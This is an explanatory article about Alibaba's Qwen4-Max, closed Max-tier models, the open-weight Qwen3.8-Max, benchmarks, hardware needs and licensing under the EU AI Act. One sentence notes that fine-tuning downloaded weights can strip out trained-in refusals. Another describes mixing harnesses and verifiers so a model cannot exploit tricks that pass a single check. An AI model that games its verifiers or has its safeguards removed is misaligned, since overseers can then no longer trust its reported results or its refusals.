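# Qwen4-Max: Alibaba's flagship AI model and its release without open weights

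## What Alibaba released, and the terms needed to understand it

Qwen4-Max is a large language model made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Qwen is Alibaba's family of these models, and "Max" is its name for the largest and most capable model of each generation. Alibaba opened a preview on 11 November 2026. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026), developers could use the preview through a subscription called the Token Plan, and Alibaba also put the model into four of its own applications: the Qwen app, Qoder, QwenWork and QwenStudio. Alibaba made the model generally available on 16 November through QwenCloud, its cloud service for its models. According to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API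 prices and a million-token context window* (2026), the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and a context window of up to one million tokens. It takes text, images and video as input.

Nobody outside Alibaba can download Qwen4-Max because the company is keeping its weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*). On launch day, 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) reported Alibaba's promise to release smaller models of the same generation. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared on 4 December, when *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced the family on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for download. Most of the real examples below use that small model because anyone can examine it.

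### Weights, licences and the API

A language model consists of a fairly short program that sets out a sequence of calculations and an enormous collection of numbers used in them. These numbers are called weights, or usually "parameters" when people count them. They start out random, and training on a vast quantity of text gradually adjusts them to give better predictions. The program produces gibberish without the weights, so having them amounts to having the model.

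Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the licence that comes with them may restrict their use. Qwen4-35B-A3B has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0. According to the company announcement relayed in 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*, developers, research institutions and businesses anywhere may download the model, deploy it and use it commercially without paying. Licences can also have legal weight beyond the contract itself. Writing about an earlier open Qwen model, Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, argued that the licence, not the architecture, was what mattered under the European Union's AI Act. Alibaba and much of the press call such releases "open source", but "open-weight" is the narrower and safer term, since a download of weights need not include the training data or the software that produced them.

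Qwen4-Max is a closed model, meaning that outsiders can use it only through its maker's services. These include apps for people and an API (application programming interface) for software. A developer's program sends a request over the internet to QwenCloud, Alibaba's computers run the model, and the program receives the answer. The developer pays for the amount of text sent and received, and has no access to the weights.

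### Tokens and the context window

That text is measured in tokens. Before a model processes a sentence, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. For example, "untranslatable" might become "un", "translat" and "able". An English token averages about three quarters of a word. The model also writes in tokens. It computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, adds one of the likely ones to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The computing needed for an answer therefore grows roughly in proportion to its length.

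The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, enough for several long novels or a large codebase. Instructions, attached documents, the conversation so far and the model's reply must all fit within the window. Alibaba Cloud publishes the limits for Qwen3.7-Max, an earlier model that also has a window of 1,000,000 tokens. It accepts up to 991,808 tokens of input and produces up to 131,072 tokens of output. Together these limits exceed the window, so a user who enters the maximum input has only 8,192 tokens left for the reply. In "thinking" mode, where the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, the input limit drops to 983,616 tokens to leave more room.

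### Base models, benchmarks and harnesses

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of material. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many documents look like that. To turn it into a product, the developer shows it examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks and reinforces whatever led to success. This later training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests, and act as an agent, which means working through a job in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

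Alibaba published measurements for Qwen4-Max-Base, the version that had only been pretrained, alongside scores for the finished model, according to Park (2026), *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. How well a base model predicts text is useful evidence about pretraining, but it does not establish how well the finished model will repair a program or draft a report.

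A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some are public, so outsiders can run them, such as Terminal-Bench, a suite of coding challenges. Others belong to the company whose model is being tested, such as Alibaba's Work360, which covers office and knowledge work. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) identifies Work360 as internal when reporting the company's comparison of Qwen4-Max with its predecessor.

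A harness is the software that runs a benchmark on a model. In a coding task, it gives the model the assignment, executes the commands the model writes, returns the results and stops the test when time or tokens run out. Better tools or a more generous limit can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. The model's own settings can also affect the score. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (智东西, 2026) noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-35B-A3B a score of 25 on its Intelligence Index at "xhigh", the highest level of reasoning effort. With less reasoning allowed, the same weights might score differently.

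### How a mixture-of-experts works

Qwen4-Max and Qwen4-35B-A3B are both mixture-of-experts models, which means that only part of the model runs for each token. The model selects that part separately for every token, in layer after layer. Stan says that only part of the model runs for each request, which is broadly right but less precise.

Inside the model, each token is a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens in the context window, and then a second network processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token goes through the whole second network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called a router that chooses among them.

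Take an invented layer with 16 experts, of which the router picks two. The router holds one learned list of numbers for each expert. It multiplies that list, entry by entry, with the token's own list and adds up the products, which gives the expert a score. Suppose expert 5 gets 2.0, expert 11 gets 1.0 and the rest get less. Experts 5 and 11 then process the token, and the other fourteen do nothing. To combine the two outputs the model needs shares that add up to one. A common rule raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

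share of expert 5 = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

share of expert 11 = e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27

The combined output is 0.73 times what expert 5 produced plus 0.27 times what expert 11 produced. It goes to the next layer, where another router chooses among other experts. The routers and experts are trained together. Despite the name, no one assigns an expert to a subject such as chemistry or contract law, and the division of labour that develops during training often doesn't match any subject a person would name.

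Suppose the invented model has ten such layers. Each expert has 100 million parameters, and each layer has another 100 million for attention and the router, which all tokens use.

| | Per layer | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 million + 16 × 100 million = 1.7 billion | 17 billion |
| Active parameters for one token | 100 million + 2 × 100 million = 0.3 billion | 3 billion |

The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. At one byte per parameter, this model takes up 17 gigabytes, all of which must be readily accessible because the next token may go to different experts. An expert that is idle for one token is likely to be used soon. If the router chose two of the 16 experts at random for each token, the chance that a given expert would still be unused after 50 tokens would be (14/16)⁵⁰, or about one in 800.

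Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes about 6 billion operations, compared with about 34 billion for a dense model of 17 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model therefore needs as much storage as a large model, but its computation per token is close to that of a small one. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing the token with earlier ones in attention, which grows as the context window fills up.

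Qwen4-35B-A3B has the same design with larger numbers. According to Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B*, its router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and one additional "shared" expert processes every token. The name gives the model's total parameters, about 35 billion, and its active parameters, a little over 3 billion (Faisal puts the active count at 3.8 billion). The total in the name leaves out a lookup table of some 20.5 billion parameters, and Hugging Face lists the whole download at 57 billion. The published size of Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters with 71 billion active, also leaves out that model's lookup table.

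The memory a model needs also depends on how precisely the computer stores each parameter. At two bytes each, 35 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes. Alibaba also released a version in a format called FP8, which uses one byte per parameter and so needs 35 gigabytes. At half a byte, the total is 17.5 gigabytes, close to the 18 gigabytes that 智东西's headline says is enough to run the model. A good home computer can have that much memory. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Qwen4-Max would need 2.4 terabytes and therefore a cluster of specialised machines.

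### What possession of the weights allows

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its maker. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists self-hosting first among the options that open weights give developers. A hospital or law firm can keep its documents on its own machines, and the model will work without an internet connection. If the licence permits, other companies can also host the model and sell access in competition with its maker.

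People who have the model's weights can also change it. Qwen's Hugging Face page has instructions for fine-tuning the small model, which means training it further on one's own data, and for making a compressed 4-bit version that needs less memory. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of a trade, but it can also remove refusals that the maker trained in, and the maker has no technical means of preventing this once someone else has the file.

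A third use of the weights is inspection. Researchers can record what happens in each layer, switch off individual experts to see what goes wrong, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Outsiders studying a closed model see only its inputs and outputs, and depend on the maker's account for the rest. For example, two parts of Qwen4-Max's design looked similar to methods that other researchers had already published, but Park could not tell whether they were the same because Alibaba had given no detailed formulas.

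A downloaded copy also stays the same, while the provider decides when to introduce and retire hosted models, even for customers who want a fixed version. In documentation from 2025, Alibaba Cloud said it typically maintained a dated version, or "snapshot", for one month after the next snapshot came out. The plain name "qwen3-max" then pointed to the snapshot of 23 September 2025, and Alibaba could redirect it to a newer one. Customers who used the plain name also got more lenient request limits.

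An API leaves these decisions with the maker. Alibaba can correct a fault in Qwen4-Max once, on its own servers, and every user gets the correction immediately. Because requests pass through its computers, it can look for misuse and keep records, subject to its terms and local law. Alibaba also arranges where data is stored. Alibaba Cloud stated in April 2026 that, for customers of its international service, it kept the point of access and stored data in Singapore, while the computing could happen anywhere except mainland China. The company can refuse a customer, a country or a type of request. It also charges for every token, generally more for output than for input, and as long as nobody else has the weights, no rival host can offer the same model at a lower price.

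## 2023 to July 2026: open Qwen models beneath a closed top tier

Alibaba's first Qwen model was closed. The company launched it in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen, a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder. On 3 August 2023, Alibaba published the weights of two much smaller models with 7 billion parameters each: Qwen-7B, a base model, and Qwen-7B-Chat, a version trained for conversation. TechNode (2023) reported that no other major Chinese technology company had yet opened a large language model.

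The licence allowed free commercial use by companies with fewer than 100 million monthly active users, and larger ones had to ask Alibaba for permission. In a statement carried by TechNode Global, the company said it wanted more developers and small businesses to benefit from generative AI. Three weeks later, Alibaba released Qwen-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat, two open models that answer questions about images (Confino, 2023, *China leaps forward in the A.I. arms race*).

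By April 2024 the open Qwen models ranged from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. The smallest fits on a phone, and the largest needs several server chips. Some licences also became looser. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a vision model with 235 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, which does not limit the number of users.

### How widely developers adopted the open models

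*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Qwen overtook Llama, Meta's open model family, in September 2025, with 325.4 million cumulative downloads against 323.7 million. Six months later, Qwen had reached 942.1 million and Llama 476.0 million. Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models that others make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

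Download counts are a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so a software company whose automated tests fetch the same small model every hour adds thousands of downloads, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for its whole staff adds one. This bias favours small models, which account for much of Qwen's lead. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads in total, about as many as all the models from six competing developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia, combined. The figures are good evidence that developers had come to use small Qwen models routinely, but much weaker evidence of demand for very large ones.

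Growth continued through the summer. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to its August report, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's own total, which included other platforms, was over 3 billion. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gave that figure as a six-month total, but it makes more sense as a cumulative total, because Alibaba had already reported a billion downloads on Hugging Face by the end of January.

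Counts of derivatives vary even more. The August report put them at 151,448, and Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face (2026) found about 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen".

### The closed Max models

These downloads did not include any Max models. The Max line goes back to at least April 2024, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates it from January 2025. That April, the Qwen team announced Qwen-Max-0428, which it described as larger than its open models. Developers could use it through an API, and people in mainland China could also use it in an app.

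Qwen-Max-0428 had a small published advantage over the best open Qwen model. It scored 8.96 on MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers out of ten, and the open 110-billion-parameter model scored 8.88. In Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, their ratings were 1186 and 1172. A 14-point lead means winning about 52 comparisons in 100. The team did not disclose the model's size or explain why it withheld the weights. In September 2024 Alibaba upgraded Qwen-Max with more training data and a larger model, and again offered it through its apps and API, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba Upgrades Flagship Model to Qwen-Max, Approaching GPT-4o Performance* (2024).

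Qwen2.5-Max, a mixture-of-experts model, followed in January 2025. The Qwen team said it had pretrained the model on over 20 trillion tokens, but Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *qwen-max* gives the model's size only as "hundred-billion parameter scale". In the launch post, the team remarked that many details of training at this scale had become public only when DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, released its V3 model. DeepSeek had published V3's weights. Alibaba learned from DeepSeek's disclosure but did not publish the weights of Qwen2.5-Max.

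The following month Alibaba (2025) called Qwen2.5-Max its "latest proprietary large language model". It reported that the model ranked seventh overall in Chatbot Arena and first in mathematics and coding. In the same announcement it mentioned two open models from January: Qwen2.5-VL, which could operate a computer or phone by looking at the screen, and Qwen2.5-1M, which accepted up to a million tokens.

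Alibaba disclosed more about Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, the model had over a trillion parameters and was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, about 80% more than the minimum stated for Qwen2.5-Max. Its architecture followed that of the open Qwen3 models, so outsiders knew the general design. The team also reported that, during training, the share of the chips' theoretical computing speed that went into useful work was 30% higher in relative terms than for Qwen2.5-Max, and that the time lost to hardware failures had fallen to a fifth.

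The weights were still unavailable, "like Alibaba's other Max models", as *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* put it, and Alibaba did not disclose the specific training data and methods. Access was again through the API and the Qwen Chat app. A million output tokens cost $6.00 on Alibaba's servers in Singapore and $3.44 on those in Beijing. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the closed model scored just behind Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model with less than a quarter of its parameters.

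On 20 April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on Model Studio (called Bailian in Chinese) and Qwen Studio. The company described it as the most powerful Qwen model so far, with large gains in agentic programming, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not release the weights of this model or of Qwen3.6-Plus, the tier below, but it did release those of two smaller models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

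Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May, this time without disclosing the parameter count, architecture, training data or detailed methods, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It did explain one idea behind the later training. Developers usually pair each practice task with one harness and one verifier, the program that decides whether the model has succeeded. Alibaba mixed many tasks, harnesses and verifiers so that the model could not rely on tricks that worked in only one combination.

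As evidence that Qwen3.7-Max could handle long tasks, Alibaba reported its own test in which the model spent 35 hours improving code that runs the attention calculation on a chip. That chip had not appeared in the model's training. The model made 1,158 tool calls, ran 432 trials of candidate code and produced a version about ten times as fast as a standard one. No independent benchmark had yet confirmed the claim about long tasks. On the Intelligence Index, an independent measure of general ability, the model ranked seventh, just behind the leading American models. It cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens.

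### Were earlier flagships open?

Up to July 2026, the weights of every Max model were closed. In August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the immediate predecessor of Qwen4-Max. The summary published with Stan's launch report on Qwen4-Max reads, "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed." Within the Max tier, that contrast is correct only for Qwen3.8-Max.

The mistake is understandable, because "flagship" has had two meanings. In the abstract of their Qwen2.5 paper, reproduced on Hugging Face, Alibaba's researchers called the 72-billion-parameter model their "open-weight flagship". At Bloomberg, Ding (2025), in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*, used the word for the Qwen3 series of April 2025, which was also open. If a flagship is the best-known model of a generation, several earlier ones were indeed open. But Qwen4-Max belongs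 to the Max tier, and its counterparts are in the middle column here:

| Generation | Closed Max model | Examples of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (2024) | Qwen-Max-0428 | Models of 0.5 to 110 billion parameters |
| Qwen2.5 (2024–2025) | Qwen2.5-Max | Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2.5-1M |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B |
| Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 (2026) | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |

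*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* makes a milder version of the same error. It describes a shift from open to closed models and dates the closed top tier from late 2025, but the top tier had been closed since at least April 2024. The evidence for a shift is stronger below the top tier, where the open Qwen3.6 models named in the article were far smaller than the 235-billion-parameter models that Alibaba had released with open weights a year earlier.

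### Free models and a paid cloud

Alibaba's executives spoke of Qwen as open source throughout this period. In March 2025, six weeks after the launch of Qwen2.5-Max, chairman Joe Tsai reaffirmed the company's commitment to open source, according to Alibaba (2025). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) reports that Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, went further that summer and said Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing". The claim is fair if it means that Alibaba had opened models of many sizes, for text, images and sound, but it does not hold for the largest size.

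Zhou Jingren, the technology chief of Alibaba Cloud, argued in an interview published as Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3* that open models would at least catch up with closed ones, so a company took a greater risk by holding its models back than by releasing them. Taken at face value, this argument applies to Max models too, but Alibaba evidently did not act on it there.

Alibaba could give away a model and charge for the computing that customers needed to adapt and run it. In early 2026, according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, Tsai contrasted companies that only develop models, which struggle to earn money from giving them away, with companies such as Alibaba and Google, which also own data centres and applications. Fortune's *Alibaba Group Holding* described the hope that developers who learned on Qwen would probably go on to use Alibaba's cloud. The plan is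 weakened because competitors can host an open model too, whereas customers who wanted a Max model had to get it from Alibaba.

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and the best-known member of its team, announced his resignation on 4 March 2026 in a post on X, quoted in Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026): "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Yu Bowen, who led post-training, left the same day. An insider quoted in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* blamed Lin's departure on competition between internal teams, while Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* also pointed to a reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to make money.

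The next day chief executive Eddie Wu told employees by email that Alibaba would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy". On 16 March the company reorganised around selling access to models, setting up the Alibaba Token Hub, a business group under Wu that combined the Qwen laboratory, the API business and several applications. Three days later, on an earnings call, Wu set a goal of more than $100 billion in annual cloud and AI revenue within five years, according to Caixin Global (2026). In VectorShift's transcript of the call, Wu names "the most intelligent models" as the top priority and says only the strongest would attract customers from many industries.

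In May, Alibaba (2026) added nearer-term targets. It expected annualized revenue from its model and application services to reach 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion) by the end of the year. According to VectorShift's transcript of the May call, Wu told analysts that most of the current revenue came from API calls and most of it from Alibaba's own models. The company had raised its per-token prices, and customers were still waiting for capacity.

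*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* infers from the change of leadership, and from Alibaba's decision to start charging for its command-line programming tool, Qwen Code, that the company now valued revenue from its best models over reach. The revenue targets support that reading. Lin's departure, however, cannot explain why the Max tier was closed, since Alibaba had withheld the weights of both Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max while he was technical lead.

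## August 2026: Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model with downloadable weights

Qwen3.8-Max is so far the only Max model whose weights Alibaba has released. Alibaba previewed it in mid-July 2026. During the preview, Alibaba charged a tenth of the standard price and ranked the model just behind Claude Fable 5, a leading model from the American company Anthropic, but published no test results, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*. Alibaba opened the API to developers worldwide on 3 August, and Qwen's GitHub page dates the release of the weights to 12 August. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) also described it as the first open release at the Max level.

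Alibaba (2026) gave the model's size as 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. The model card, a page of specifications that Qwen published with the weights, lists 92 layers. Each has 512 experts, from which the router picks ten, and a shared expert that processes every token. These figures make it possible to work out where the parameters are. If an expert consists of the usual three grids of 8,192 by 2,048 numbers, its size is

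3 × 8,192 × 2,048 ≈ 50.3 million parameters.

The model has 513 experts in each of 92 layers. Together they hold about 2.375 trillion parameters, nearly all of the model's total. Eleven experts per layer process each token, and these account for about 51 billion of the active parameters. Most of the other 44 billion are in the attention layers.

### What the download left out

Alibaba named the downloadable version Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and kept the name Qwen3.8-Max for the hosted service. The hosted model takes text, images and video, but the downloadable one takes only text. Users cannot switch image input back on because the files contain no vision weights, according to *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The lack of image input is also a loss for programmers, because Alibaba had trained the model to look at the pages and documents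 it produced and check them for faults, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* explains.

The downloadable model also reasons in writing before every answer. Users can set the effort to low, medium or xhigh, but only the hosted version lets them turn reasoning off. The downloadable model lacks Alibaba's built-in tools, and its default context window is 262,144 tokens, compared with a million on the hosted service. The model card and vLLM's guide both say that users can extend the window to 1,010,000 tokens.

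Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that Alibaba released on 14 August, kept its image input, so leaving it out of the larger model looks like a commercial choice. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* calls this a common arrangement, in which a developer releases the core of a model openly and keeps an enhanced version to sell through its cloud.

### Kimi K3 and the market's response

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, had already released a larger open-weight model. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Fortune (2026). Opper's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B* is therefore wrong to call Alibaba's model the largest open-weight language model published up to then.

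Demand for K3 was so heavy that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). Moonshot published a technical report and some of the software it used to run K3, while Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max's weights without a technical report. The Decoder reported that independent tests found K3 well behind the best Western models in cybersecurity and difficult mathematics.

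Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, up from 47 for Qwen3.7-Max. That placed it fifth overall and second among open models, behind K3 at 60. Two days after Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, which also scored 60. The timing suggests that competition influenced Alibaba's decision to open the model, since other Chinese laboratories had been overtaking one another with open models while Alibaba kept its best ones closed.

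Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong and 4.5% in premarket trading in New York on 3 August, when the company announced the hosted model, its test results and the coming weights. Because investors were reacting to all three at once, the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of releasing the weights. Citi's analysts thought the rapid succession of releases was pushing businesses to choose a model for each task instead of committing to one supplier, which makes it easier for a challenger to win customers but harder to keep them.

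Few people seem to have downloaded the full model. An undated reading of Hugging Face's counter shows 978 downloads in a month, compared with the more than 3 billion downloads that Alibaba reports for the whole Qwen family. The compressed versions are counted separately, so the model's total downloads are higher.

### Alibaba's test results in August

The model card compares Qwen3.8-Max with its predecessor and three American models. These are some of the scores:

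| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 74.5 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 21.6 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 64.8 | 93.0 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 31.3 | 53.4 | 48.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
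| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 94.1 |

The gains over Qwen3.7-Max are largest on tasks that take many steps. The score more than doubled on DeepSWE but barely changed on GPQA Diamond, which consists of single questions.

The full 31-row table gives limited support to Alibaba's July claim that only Fable 5 was better. Of the 26 benchmarks with a score for Fable 5, Qwen3.8-Max was ahead on seven, level on two and behind on 17. It did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 13 wins, 14 losses and one tie, but four of those wins were on tests that Alibaba had built.

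Small differences in the table mean little because the test conditions varied. For Terminal-Bench, Alibaba ran its own model ten times in the Claude Code harness with a five-hour limit, but took its rivals' best published scores from other harnesses. This difference in testing could easily account for the model's two-point lead over Fable 5. On DeepSWE, Alibaba tried two harnesses and reported the better result. The PaperBench score is an average of three runs in a mode that tests only the code, with the language model Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Test conditions are less likely to explain why Qwen3.8-Max trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 16 points on DeepSWE, especially since Alibaba had every reason to present its model favorably.

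Outside rankings also placed the model near the top. In Arena's blind votes it came fifth for text, second for images and fourth for front-end programming (building the visible part of websites and apps). It scored 51.3% on Artificial Analysis's simulation of requests from bank customers, the highest of any model. But it used more tokens than its rivals, which raised the cost of each task. Alibaba's own demonstrations included a coding project on which the model worked alone for 16 days.

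On 2 September Alibaba released an updated snapshot, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, with further training for coding and office work. According to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026), its front-end programming score on Arena rose by 22 points to 1,691, which put it first. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 of 100 comparisons. LLM Reference's *Qwen3.8-Max-0902* lists the snapshot as available only through the API, at unchanged prices, so the downloadable weights were no longer the latest version three weeks after Alibaba released them.

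### What it takes to run the model

The weights should take up 2.4 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter and 1.2 at 4 bits, but the real files are somewhat larger. The 4-bit versions, for example, also store scaling factors for small blocks of parameters and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. vLLM's guide gives these sizes, converted here to terabytes, and the number of Nvidia B300 chips it recommends:

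| Precision | By arithmetic | Actual files | B300 chips (268 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4.8 TB | 4.89 TB | 24 |
| 8 bits | 2.4 TB | 2.50 TB | 16 |
| 4 bits | 1.2 TB | 1.45 TB | 8 |

The chips must hold the text being processed as well as the weights, so the guide allows about a fifth more memory than the files occupy. At 8 bits that comes to just under 3,000 gigabytes, which twelve chips could hold. The guide recommends sixteen because the usual way of splitting the model requires the number of chips to divide evenly into its 64 attention heads, the parallel units that do the comparing in an attention layer.

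Even the 4-bit version therefore needs a full server with eight of the newest data-centre chips, or sixteen older H200s. Cloud companies, large businesses and well-funded research institutes can buy or rent such machines. A law firm or hospital would more realistically use Qwen3.8-27B, which takes up about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and, according to Alibaba, can run on a laptop.

The hardware is also worth its cost only with many users. In one vLLM test of the 4-bit version on eight chips, each chip processed 108 input and output tokens a second when the server handled one request at a time, and 2,170 when it handled 128 at once. Each user waited longer at the higher load, but total throughput was about twenty times as high. A company with a few dozen occasional users would leave most of that capacity idle.

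Other developers did use the weights. Red Hat AI, for instance, published a version with some of the experts removed, which shrank the 4-bit files by about a fifth. For people without the hardware to run the model, Vercel's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* offers the open version through a gateway that passes requests to whoever runs it. But Vercel refers its users to Alibaba Cloud's terms, so the listing does not establish that a competitor was running the weights.

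It is also unclear whether any independent host charged less than Alibaba. Alibaba charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, or 12 and 36 yuan in China, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). That was already low compared with Claude Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*.

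### A licence aimed at competing hosts

Alibaba licensed Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but wrote a separate licence, the Qwen3.8-Max License, for the large model. 华尔街见闻 reports that this licence lets anyone use, modify, host and redistribute the model, and sell products derived from it. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently.

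The stricter condition applies to companies that sell access to the model or offer an "AI work assistant". If the corporate group's total revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve consecutive months, the company needs a separate licence from Alibaba before using the model commercially. A cloud company that takes in $60 million a year would therefore need one even if it earned only $1 million from Qwen.

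eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) argues that any truly successful enterprise would eventually have to pay Alibaba. That goes too far, since the article itself notes that the requirement does not cover internal use. A bank with billions in revenue could run the model for its own staff without asking.

Alibaba's 2023 licence required any company whose product passed 100 million monthly users to get permission. Under the new licence, having a large audience only obliges a company to name the model, and the companies that need permission are mainly those that might compete with Alibaba's cloud. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a similar structure with different thresholds.

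### Is it open source under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act exempts some developers of open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for developers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026, ten days before Alibaba published the weights.

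Qwen3.8-Max very probably does not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines on the Act that a licence is not free and open-source if it requires separate commercial licences for specific uses. It also treats charging for use above a certain scale as monetisation, which rules out the exemption too. The Commission accepts requirements to credit the developer and proportionate safety restrictions, but a $50 million revenue threshold for hosting companies is neither. Constantin raised a similar doubt about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller open model that Alibaba released later in August. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

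A more generous licence might not have helped. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. Alibaba has not disclosed how much text it used for Qwen3.8-Max, but Qwen3-Max had 36 trillion tokens. With the same amount, the total would be

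6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations,

or twice the threshold. The model would stay below it only if Alibaba had used less than about 17.5 trillion tokens, fewer than for Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, but unless Alibaba did so successfully, even an Apache 2.0 licence would not have brought Qwen3.8-Max within the exemption.

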